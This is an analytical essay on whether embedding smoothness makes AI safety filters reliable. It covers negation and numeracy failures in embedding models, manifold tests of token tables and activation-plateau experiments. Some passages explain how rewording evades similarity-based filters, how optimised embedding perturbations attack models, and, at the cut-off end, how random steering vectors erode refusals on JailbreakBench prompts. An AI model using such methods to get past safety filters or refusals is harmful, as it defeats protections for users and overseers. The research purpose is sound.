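# Semantic smoothness of embeddings: safety property or attack surface?

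## What does it mean for an embedding to be smooth?

An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. Language models turn text into embeddings before they do anything else with it. Search engines, recommendation systems and safety filters use embeddings to compare texts because comparing numbers is faster than comparing meanings directly. *Vector embeddings*, OpenAI's guide to its embedding models, gives the rule of thumb that developers use: "Small distances suggest high relatedness".

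Researchers call an embedding smooth when a small change in a vector makes little difference, but the term is loose. The difference may be in meaning or behaviour, and the claim may be that similar texts have nearby vectors or that nearby vectors represent similar texts. A safety filter can depend on one of these claims while the available evidence supports another.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model looks up each token's vector, called the token embedding, in a table. In gpt-oss-120b, this vector consists of 2,880 numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, 36 in this model, and each layer reads the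 current vector and adds an update to it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes the same design in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and compares the running total to a working memory.

A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer of a model (many papers call it an "activation" or "latent representation"). The token embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden states vary because the layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens.

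A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text, usually produced by a separate model trained for the purpose. OpenAI's two current embedding models return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. Which texts get similar vectors depends on the model's training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases together, which will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two share so little wording.

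Two measures of closeness recur, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The Euclidean length of a vector, written |v|, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the distance between two vectors is |u − v|. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it ignores length. For vectors of length 1, the two measures are interchangeable because |u − v|² = 2 − 2·cos(u, v). *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), a study of systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, uses distance thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which correspond to cosines of about 0.88, 0.75 and 0.60.

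A classifier assigns a label to each vector, and its decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

Chat models also have something like a decision boundary. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with requests for illicit advice, among others. We can then treat the model as a classifier with the labels "refuse" and "comply", though this is a simplification, and a dated one for some models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes binary refusal boundaries as brittle and replaces them with a reward that penalises unsafe answers by severity and gives credit for partial help. Whether the behaviour of a model trained this way has "changed" depends on how finely an experimenter sorts its answers.

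### Three claims under one word

Let x and y be texts, E(x) the embedding of x, and d(x, y) the distance between two texts in meaning. Paraphrase closeness is the claim that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors:

|E(x) − E(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

The Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A search engine relies on this bound whenever it must find a document that expresses the query's meaning in different words.

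Neighbour agreement is the converse, that texts with nearby vectors have similar meanings:

d(x, y) ≤ K · |E(x) − E(y)|

A filter that blocks every text close to a known attack needs both claims to hold. Without paraphrase closeness, an attacker can evade the filter by rewording the attack, and without neighbour agreement, the filter also blocks harmless texts.

Output stability concerns what a model or classifier f does with a vector v:

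f(v) = f(v + δ) for every |δ| ≤ r

Here δ is a perturbation (a change added to the vector), and r is its maximum allowed length. A certificate is a proof that the formula holds for a given v and r. The formula does not include the distance d, so it does not depend on meaning.

A toy case shows that some of the claims can hold while others fail. It uses the sentences "Lock the door", "Make sure the door is locked" and "Unlock the door". The first two are 0.1 apart in meaning, and each is 1 away from the third. The embedding is a single number, and a classifier outputs "unlock" for every number above a threshold. The example uses L = 1, K = 1.2 and r = 0.3.

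| Positions of the three sentences | Threshold | Paraphrase closeness | Neighbour agreement | Output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.5 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.05 | holds | holds | fails |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.5 | holds | fails | holds |
| 0, 2, 4 | 3 | fails | holds | holds |

With the threshold at 0.05, the embedding is as good as before, but the boundary falls between two paraphrases, so a small perturbation can move either one across it. The crowded embedding, with all three sentences between 0 and 0.02, is perfectly stable, but the classifier mistakes "Unlock the door" for its opposite. In the scattered embedding, no two sentences are close, so sentences with different meanings never appear similar, but the paraphrases are twenty times as far apart as L = 1 allows.

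The constants have to be fixed beforehand, because any finite set of texts with distinct vectors satisfies neighbour agreement for some K. Even the crowded embedding satisfies it if K can be as large as 100. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that embed graphs, which can give different vectors to every pair of graphs they can distinguish and still place the two graphs in some pairs arbitrarily close together. Such a difference is of little use if it is smaller than the noise.

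A map is bi-Lipschitz when it satisfies both of the first two inequalities. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) wanted this property so that a classifier could recognise inputs unlike its training data. They argued that the upper bound keeps hidden states from reacting to meaningless changes, and the lower bound keeps them from ignoring meaningful ones. They also observed that ordinary training guarantees neither bound, and that a standard classifier's confidence reflects an input's distance from the decision boundary rather than from the training data.

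The two inequalities can conflict. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), on models that embed images and captions in one space, considers captions that swap attributes, such as "a red car with a blue dog" and "a blue car with a red dog", which describe different scenes with the same words. Keeping near-variants together improves search, but a test of which object has which colour requires the embedding to hold these two captions apart. If both captions have a cosine of at least 0.95 with a neutral caption that leaves the pairing open, geometry alone limits the distance between them to about 0.62.

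A model's output can be provably stable even when the meaning of its input changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They distinguished failures of sensitivity, where the model's answer changes but the true label does not, from failures of invariance, where the true label changes but the model's answer does not. One model they attacked was certified to keep the correct label on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Within that limit, they altered images until people read a different digit. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing. The certificate was valid, but the region it covered included images of other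 digits.

The first two claims are about pairs of texts, so they apply only to vectors that some text produces. Output stability covers every point within distance r of v, and most of those points don't correspond to any text. For example, the token table of gpt-oss-120b contains only 201,088 points in a space of 2,880 dimensions. The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of vector space and the set of sentences it is supposed to represent.

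The other difficulty is d itself, because nobody can measure distance in meaning directly. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant does not apply directly to text. A common substitute for d is Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It meets the mathematical definition of a distance but is a poor guide to meaning, since "lock" and "unlock" have opposite meanings and differ by only two characters. A better substitute is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance which always ranks same-label inputs closer than different-label ones is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example. Experiments therefore use stand-ins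 for d, such as human similarity ratings or sentence pairs that people have labelled as paraphrases, and any result about the first two claims depends on the stand-in.

### How small is a small change?

The radius r needs a unit. Many experiments perturb a vector with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each coordinate, and papers commonly report the noise's standard deviation σ per coordinate. A small σ can still produce a large perturbation. Each coordinate adds σ² on average to the squared length of the noise, so in d dimensions (d now being the number of coordinates) the squared length averages dσ² and the length is about σ√d. With σ = 0.02 and 1,024 dimensions, the length is about 0.02 × 32 = 0.64. Many embedding models, including OpenAI's, return vectors of length 1, so this noise is nearly two-thirds as long as the vector. In 3,072 dimensions, the same σ gives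 noise of length 1.11, which is longer than the vector.

The length of the noise is close to 0.64 in almost every draw. *Experiments with Random Projection* (Dasgupta, 2013) describes how high-dimensional Gaussian noise gathers in a thin shell of radius σ√d, and gives a bound on the exceptions. For 1,024 dimensions and σ = 0.02, the bound puts the chance of a length outside the range from 0.45 to 0.78 below one in 20,000. Almost no draw is small, even though each coordinate is most likely to be close to zero. The coordinates of a unit vector in 1,024 dimensions are themselves small, typically 1/32, or about 0.03, so a change of 0.02 is large in comparison.

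Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the vector it disturbs, so the cosine between the original and the noisy copy is about 1/√(1 + 0.64²), or 0.84. Whether 0.84 counts as close depends on the model. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that the average cosine between randomly paired comments is 0.924 for DeBERTa, a general-purpose text encoder, and 0.520 and 0.111 for the sentence encoders BGE and mpnet. A cosine of 0.84 is therefore below the average for random pairs under DeBERTa but far above it under mpnet.

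Hidden states add a further complication because their lengths aren't fixed at 1. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the geometry of arithmetic in three models with 4,096-dimensional hidden states. The lengths vary so widely that they repeated the whole analysis with every state rescaled to unit length. Length also affects the computation less than direction does, because most current models normalise a hidden state before each layer uses it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, a coordinate can then grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes. A perturbation of length 1 may therefore be a large change in one model and a negligible one in another.

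A perturbation's size is best measured as a fraction of the length of the vector it changes, although using the same fraction for every model doesn't guarantee an equal test. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scales noise this way across several model families. The Pythia and StarCoder families, which have long hidden states at the first layer and so received more noise in absolute terms, were less robust. OpenLLaMa, which has the shortest, was the most robust. One possible reason is that later layers add updates whose size doesn't depend on the noise, and these can outweigh a small disturbance more easily than a large one.

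### Where the doubt came from

Machine learning relied on smoothness long before language models. *Representation Learning* (2012), a survey of how networks learn useful features, lists it as the most basic assumption in the field: if x ≈ y, then generally f(x) ≈ f(y). A classifier trained on a photograph of a cat should give the same label to a photograph that differs from it by a few specks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that this assumption fails in deep networks for inputs that are very close together. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a wrong label. They reliably found such changes, often too faint for a person to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, random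 noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel left 51% of the images correctly classified, while the optimised changes, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left none.

The team also looked for the cause in the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Multiplying these constants gives an upper bound for the whole network, which grows quickly with depth. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the bound is 1,024. A small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because the worst cases of the separate layers need not coincide.

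*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, have the same weakness, so depth may not be the cause, and is at least not the only one. A linear classifier scores an input by its dot product with a fixed vector w. A perturbation of length r that points along w shifts the score by r·|w|, while a random perturbation of the same length typically shifts it by only r·|w|/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a digit image of 784 pixels, the first shift is 28 times as large as the second. Most directions barely change the score, but an attacker needs only one that changes it a lot. For the same reason, a model's tolerance of random noise is weak evidence for output stability, which covers every direction.

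These experiments concerned images, whose pixels can change by any amount. Text changes a whole token at a time, so someone typing into a chat window cannot add an arbitrary δ to an embedding, but someone who holds the model's weights can. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to language models by optimising embeddings that correspond to no word. They judged the problem of adversarial attacks still largely unsolved after a decade.

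## Do nearby vectors have similar meanings?

Paraphrase closeness and neighbour agreement concern embeddings alone, so researchers can test both on ordinary sentences, without an attacker. Embedding models generally place texts on the same subject close together, but they are much less reliable at separating those that contradict each other, largely because of how developers train them.

### What training rewards

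Early word embeddings were learned from co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other. Word2vec (2013) adjusts each word's vector to better predict the surrounding words. "Sofa" and "couch" appear among the same words, so their vectors get similar adjustments and end up close together. But "hot" and "cold" also share most of their surrounding words, such as "water", "weather" and "too", so the training does little to separate their vectors.

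Sentence-embedding models usually go through contrastive training. The developer collects pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, and groups the pairs into batches. For each text x in a batch, training raises its cosine similarity with its partner x⁺ and lowers its similarity with the other texts, the negatives. A common form of the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

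loss = −log( exp(cos(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(x, y)/τ) )

The sum runs over every candidate partner y in the batch, including x⁺, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in cosine. The loss is close to zero when x⁺ is clearly the most similar candidate. The loss directly rewards paraphrase closeness and also penalises violations of neighbour agreement, but only within the batch.

A batch may contain no difficult cases. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, some of which the developers turned into embedding models using about 1.2 million pairs. In many pairs, the two texts shared much of their wording. The batches mixed topics, so the negatives were usually about something else. The developers did not search for hard negatives, which are texts that resemble x but do not match it, such as its negation. A model can do well at this task by recognising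 subject matter and vocabulary, and it may never have to distinguish a statement from its negation.

### One sentence, its paraphrase and its negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human annotators rated the paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. In eight of nine embedding models, the negation had a higher cosine similarity to the original sentence than the paraphrase did, and in the ninth the two were tied.

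| Model | Cosine with negation | Cosine with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Comparisons are meaningful only within a row, because the models' cosines fall in different parts of the scale. In Cao's tests, the E5 models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that annotators considered dissimilar.

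For gte-base-en-v1.5, the cosines correspond to distances of 0.60 for the paraphrase and 0.35 for the negation. Any filter that flags everything within a fixed distance of the first sentence, and that flags the paraphrase, therefore also flags the negation. A certificate with a radius of 0.35 around the first sentence would also cover the negation.

The loss formula shows how training can leave such an error in place. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the batch contains the paraphrase, which has a cosine of 0.82 with the first sentence, and 63 unrelated texts, which each have a cosine of 0.20 with it. The loss is then about 0.0003, which leaves almost nothing to reduce. If the batch also contains the negation, at 0.94, the loss rises to about 2.5. Training therefore pushes the first sentence and its negation strongly apart only if the negation is in the batch.

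The polar bear sentences are worse than a typical case. Cao also ran a larger test on STSB, a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Among pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the first sentence was closer to its partner than to its own negation in 77% of cases, on average across the models. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Cao concluded that the models treat a negated sentence as roughly similar to the original.

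Whether this is a mistake depends on how we define d, the distance in meaning. The STSB scale gives 0.2 to two texts that share only a topic and 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and it has no rule for negation. Someone who searches for polar bear DNA and obesity probably also wants the articles that deny a link, and Cao warns that fine-tuning a model on negation may make it worse at retrieval. These models satisfy neighbour agreement fairly well if d measures relatedness, as in OpenAI's rule of thumb, but often violate it if d measures whether two texts make the same claim.

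### Antonyms, swapped roles and word order

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models on controlled changes of meaning. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph according to a rule, and turns the result back into text. For example, swapping the roles in "The snake bites the tiger" produces "The tiger bites the snake". Another model then checks that the two sentences contradict each other. An embedding model fails a case if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a paraphrase.

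The models failed 31% of the cases with antonyms, 29% of those with negation and 21% of those with swapped roles. They failed less often when the program left out a detail (10%) or used a more general word, such as "animal" for "snake" (9%).

A model can fail because it places the altered sentence too close to the original or the paraphrase too far away. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases, which helps to distinguish these causes. The PAWS paraphrases reuse most of the original words, and the ones ChatGPT wrote reuse far fewer. The program altered sentences in the same way for both. On a combined accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the best model, sentence-t5-large, got 0.95 on PAWS and 0.80 on the ChatGPT collection. The score of jina-embeddings-v2-base-en fell from 0.93 to 0.60, and that of LaBSE from 0.97 to 0.54. Many of the failures therefore seem to occur because the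 models place paraphrases too far from the original when the wording changes.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages. Each case has an English text, an altered version of it, and a translation of the original. The embedding model should place the translation closer to the original than to the altered version, and no model did this in every case. Negation was the easiest of four changes to detect, although it was among the hardest in *Sentence Smith*.

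The two set-ups explain at least part of this difference. In *Sentence Smith*, the altered sentence has an advantage because it shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. In *ALEE*, the model compares two similar English texts with a text in another language, so neither has much of an advantage. A small shift in the vector is therefore enough to reveal a negation in *ALEE*, but the same shift may be too small to outweigh the difference in wording in *Sentence Smith*.

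Accuracy in *ALEE* was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences. The program altered only one sentence in each paragraph, and because a single vector represents the whole text, one changed claim probably affects the vector less as the text gets longer. Larger models built on decoders, the design behind chat models, did no better than smaller encoders. LaBSE, whose developers did use hard negatives, ranked at or near the top in *ALEE* but only 16th of 29 in *Sentence Smith*. It was trained to match sentences with their translations, so hard negatives may help only on tasks that resemble the training.

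Word order causes similar errors. Jina AI, a developer of embedding models, reports that jina-embeddings-v3 gives a cosine similarity of 0.98 between "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and a version in which the movie comes first. It gives 0.93 between "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and a meaningless rearrangement of the same words.

Two vectors with a high cosine can still encode the difference in meaning between their texts. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that embed images and captions in one space, and subtracts the vector for a concept from the vector for "not" followed by that concept. The difference was 31% as long as the embedding, and the differences for separate concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The text encoder therefore does represent negation. But cosine similarity combines all the coordinates into one number,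 and what the two texts have in common can dominate it.

This suggests two kinds of remedy. Cao left the models unchanged and gave more weight to the coordinates that best separate paraphrases from negations, but only for tasks where negation matters, which improved results significantly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead describes fine-tuning on sets of contrasting sentences written by a language model, and reports that the variety of examples mattered more than the number. Both remedies require the developer to know in advance which distinction matters.

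### Changed numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One question, for example, is which investor owns over 15% of a company. In the correct answer, an investor owns 20%, and in the wrong one, the same investor owns 5%. An embedding model passes if the question has a higher cosine similarity to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

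Thirteen models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended heavily on the format of the numbers. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% with numbers such as 0.8, but the models averaged exactly 50% with four-digit integers. Extra training on financial text did not clearly help, since Fin-E5 did about as well as the general model it came from.

This test also requires a model to compare quantities, so it does not measure neighbour agreement alone. A model could place the two answers far apart and still rank the wrong one first. Deng and colleagues therefore also measured distances. They inserted every number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholding and embedded the results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The cosines between sentences with consecutive numbers were close to 1, and higher than those between the bare numbers. Holdings of 500 and 501 may be similar enough to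 justify such a high cosine. But the models generally did better on the questions when the researchers removed most of the surrounding words, which supports their view that context weakens the signal from the number.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two bare numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. Such a model may place 1999 closer to 1099 than to 2000.

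### The manifold tests

Benchmarks sample particular pairs of texts, but researchers can also study the shape of a model's whole token table. A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension around every point. The surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional manifold because any small enough patch looks like a flat sheet. A sheet with a wire attached is not a manifold, because the area around the joint looks like neither a sheet nor a line.

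According to the manifold hypothesis, data lie close to a gently curved manifold, usually with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Many methods for analysing language models assume this. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the hypothesis on the token embeddings of four models with downloadable weights.

Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token as r grows. On a manifold of dimension D, the count grows in proportion to r^D, so doubling r multiplies the count by four on a surface (D = 2) and by eight in a solid (D = 3). Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r therefore gives a straight line with slope D. If the slope changes by a statistically significant amount, the token fails the test.

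A more lenient test allows for a fibre bundle, which here means roughly a manifold with some thickness. A long, narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional within a small circle but almost like a line within a circle much wider than the strip. The slope can therefore fall as r grows, and a token fails this test only if the slope rises. Robinson and colleagues ran the test separately for smaller and larger radii.

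| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Fail fibre bundle test (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, and the exact counts are uncertain. A token failed if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the manifold hypothesis were true, was below 0.001. Without a correction for the number of tests, about 50 of GPT-2's tokens and 32 of Mistral's would fail even if every token were regular. But Robinson and colleagues describe their minimum p-values as accounting for multiple testing.

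The overall conclusion does not depend on the counts, because a manifold has to be regular at every point and one irregular token is enough to rule it out. The smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens. The estimated dimension also varies far more than it should on a single manifold. At smaller radii in Mistral-7B, it is 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

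A failure can indicate either a true singularity, like the joint between the sheet and the wire, or strong curvature. Passing does not prove that there are no irregularities, because the test may have missed one.

The failing tokens include "affect", "wins" and "laughable" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause some of the irregularities. Training also matters, since Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different failing tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) links shape to meaning more directly, finding that tokens with a low local dimension often belong to clusters of related meaning, unlike tokens with a high one. Neighbours may therefore be more similar in meaning around some tokens than around others.

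### From irregular tokens to unstable answers

Robinson and colleagues infer that if two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains a failing token, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. Part of their argument is that a longer prompt does not reliably remove the irregularity. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold, the space of token sequences can be a manifold for at most every other length.

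Second, the irregularity can carry over to the output. Let w be the number of tokens in the context window, ℓ the number of coordinates in a token embedding, and d the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain all the token embeddings. A generic transformer preserves the shape of the input space in m collected output tokens if 2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w. For Mistral-7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the stricter estimate of d is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia-6.9B also meets the condition with the stricter estimate, but GPT-2 and Llemma-7B meet it only with the lower estimates of d from larger radii.

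The prediction about prompts is a hypothesis. The theorem is about shape and does not predict how much the answers will vary. It is also "generic", meaning that it holds for almost all possible transformers but may not hold for a particular trained one. Robinson and colleagues did not measure responses to prompts containing the failing tokens, leaving that to future experiments.

The tests also do not apply to sentence embeddings. They use only the token table, and the paper warns that embedding each token in a sequence separately is different from embedding the whole sequence. The tests do not measure neighbour agreement either, because they count the tokens in a ball without considering what those tokens mean. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" could be neighbours throughout a perfectly smooth surface, and an irregular token could have only synonyms around it.

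### The space between embeddings

Even if the token embeddings did lie on a manifold, almost every point on it would correspond to no token. The surrounding space is even emptier. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions. If their embeddings all lay within a ball of radius 1, and each represented every point within 0.5 of itself, the represented points would fill less than one part in 10²²⁶ of the ball. This is because halving the radius of a ball in 768 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁷⁶⁸.

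There are more sentence embeddings than token embeddings because tokens can combine in many ways. But there are only finitely many texts of a given maximum length, while even a tiny ball in embedding space contains infinitely many points. If someone adds Gaussian noise to a sentence embedding, the probability that the result exactly matches the embedding of another text is zero, although one may be nearby.

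Neighbour agreement compares texts, so it does not apply to most nearby vectors, which do not correspond to any text. For these vectors, the claim that a slightly perturbed embedding "still means the same thing" is undefined rather than false. This embedding gap becomes a practical problem when a certificate covers a whole region of them.

One way to fill the gap is to give each point the meaning of the nearest text. Whether a move changes the meaning then depends heavily on its direction. Suppose the polar bear sentence and its negation were the only two texts. They are 0.35 apart under gte-base-en-v1.5, so moving 0.18 from the sentence straight towards its negation would change the meaning. Random noise of length 0.64, as in the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions, would almost never change it, because typically only about 0.02 of the noise points towards the negation. The rule also makes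 the meaning jump at the halfway point, even though the vector hardly changes there.

The alternative is to define a vector's meaning by what a model does with it. Nearby vectors then have similar meanings if the model produces similar outputs for them. Experimenters can measure this directly, because the layers of a language model accept any vector of the right size, even one that no text produced.

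## How far can a model's internal state move before its behaviour changes?

To test output stability, researchers change a hidden state partway through a model's layers, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. On ordinary text, moderate changes have little effect on the output. Most refusals of harmful requests also survive random changes, but published failure rates range from 1% to 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the size of the changes and in how researchers counted failures.

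### Flat regions and steep boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) moved a hidden state in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. Let A and B be the hidden states of the two prompts' last tokens after the first layer. The team ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far each replacement shifted the final hidden state.

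Janiak and colleagues moved a hidden state of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, along a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the model's top prediction for the next word is "quiet". The second replaced "very" with "in", which makes the top prediction "a". Along the line, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that each prompt's hidden state lies in a stable region, where the output is nearly constant, and that the line crosses a boundary between the two regions.

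For similar prompts, such as ones about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at an almost steady rate. The team took this as a sign that both hidden states lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its own final value, so every curve ends at 1 however little the output changed. A straight line therefore suggests that there is no boundary between the two states, but it doesn't show how much the output changed.

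A repeat of the test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the curves were close to straight lines. The jump grew steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. Several other model families gave similar results, with Google's Gemma as the exception.

A steeper jump makes hidden states well inside a region more stable and those near a boundary less stable. The output has to change by the same total amount between A and B, so flatter ends require a steeper middle. If the whole change happens within a tenth of the path, the output moves ten times as fast there as it would if it changed steadily along the whole path. Janiak and colleagues also saw hints that regions split during training, which would bring boundaries closer to some hidden states.

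### Which directions matter

Interpolation tests only the direction that leads from one prompt to another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared many directions. They rotated a hidden state a by an angle α towards a direction u, where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to a:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · u

The researchers rotated the last token's hidden state at layer 2, using 30 five-token snippets of web text, and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. Rotation leaves the state's length unchanged, so the test isolates the effect of direction. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern they call an activation plateau. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that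 the less responsive direction could cause.

Some of the directions represented concepts. The gender direction, for example, is the average difference between the hidden states of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers made 33 such directions, for concepts including wealth, natural languages and programming languages, and asked whether the model reacts more to a pure concept direction than to a mixture of two.

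Let x and y be the amounts of two directions in the smallest mixture that breaks the plateau, and let x₁ and y₁ be the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. The researchers fitted an exponent p to the equation

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

Suppose moving 1 unit along either direction alone breaks the plateau. If p is 2, an equal mixture needs 0.71 units of each, for a total length of 1, so it is as effective as either direction alone. If p is infinite, the mixture needs the full unit of each, for a total length of 1.41, because their effects do not combine.

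| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concept differences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation in the hidden states | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

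A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match these directions to concepts. For the concept differences, the median exponent p was 2.30, and the exponents averaged above 2 in all six models tested: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

The theory behind the test starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. The concept directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and each active concept produces faint false signals along the others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these signals while still responding to real ones, so it must respond differently to concept directions than to other directions. When the exponent p is 2, the response has at most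 as many independent directions as the hidden state has dimensions, so it cannot single out more concepts than that. This limit does not apply when p is above 2.

The effect is small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% longer than a pure direction. The true p may be higher, because the concept directions are approximations. In a toy network with exactly known concepts, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers used directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the real ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus, such as a general robustness learned in training. A high p alone does not identify a concept, since their preliminary searches for high values found directions that did not behave like concepts.

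Differences in raw sensitivity between directions matter more for output stability than p does. Those differences don't appear in p because it measures each direction in units of that direction's own threshold. On one output measure, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. No single radius r therefore describes how far a hidden state can safely move in every direction, and a radius estimated from random noise will be too large for many concept directions.

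### Random steering and refusal

The plateau experiments used neutral text and disturbed a single token. Steering adds the same vector to the hidden states of many tokens while the model runs. Developers and researchers use it to change a model's style or behaviour without retraining. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested how steering affects refusal, including when the vector points in a random direction.

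They set the vector's length to c times the average length of the hidden states at the chosen layer, with c between 0.25 and 2, and added the vector to every ordinary token of the prompt and the response. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests. The unsteered models refused all of them. A language model judged the responses and counted nonsense as safe. People checked its verdicts and found that 94% of the responses it had called harmful were harmful.

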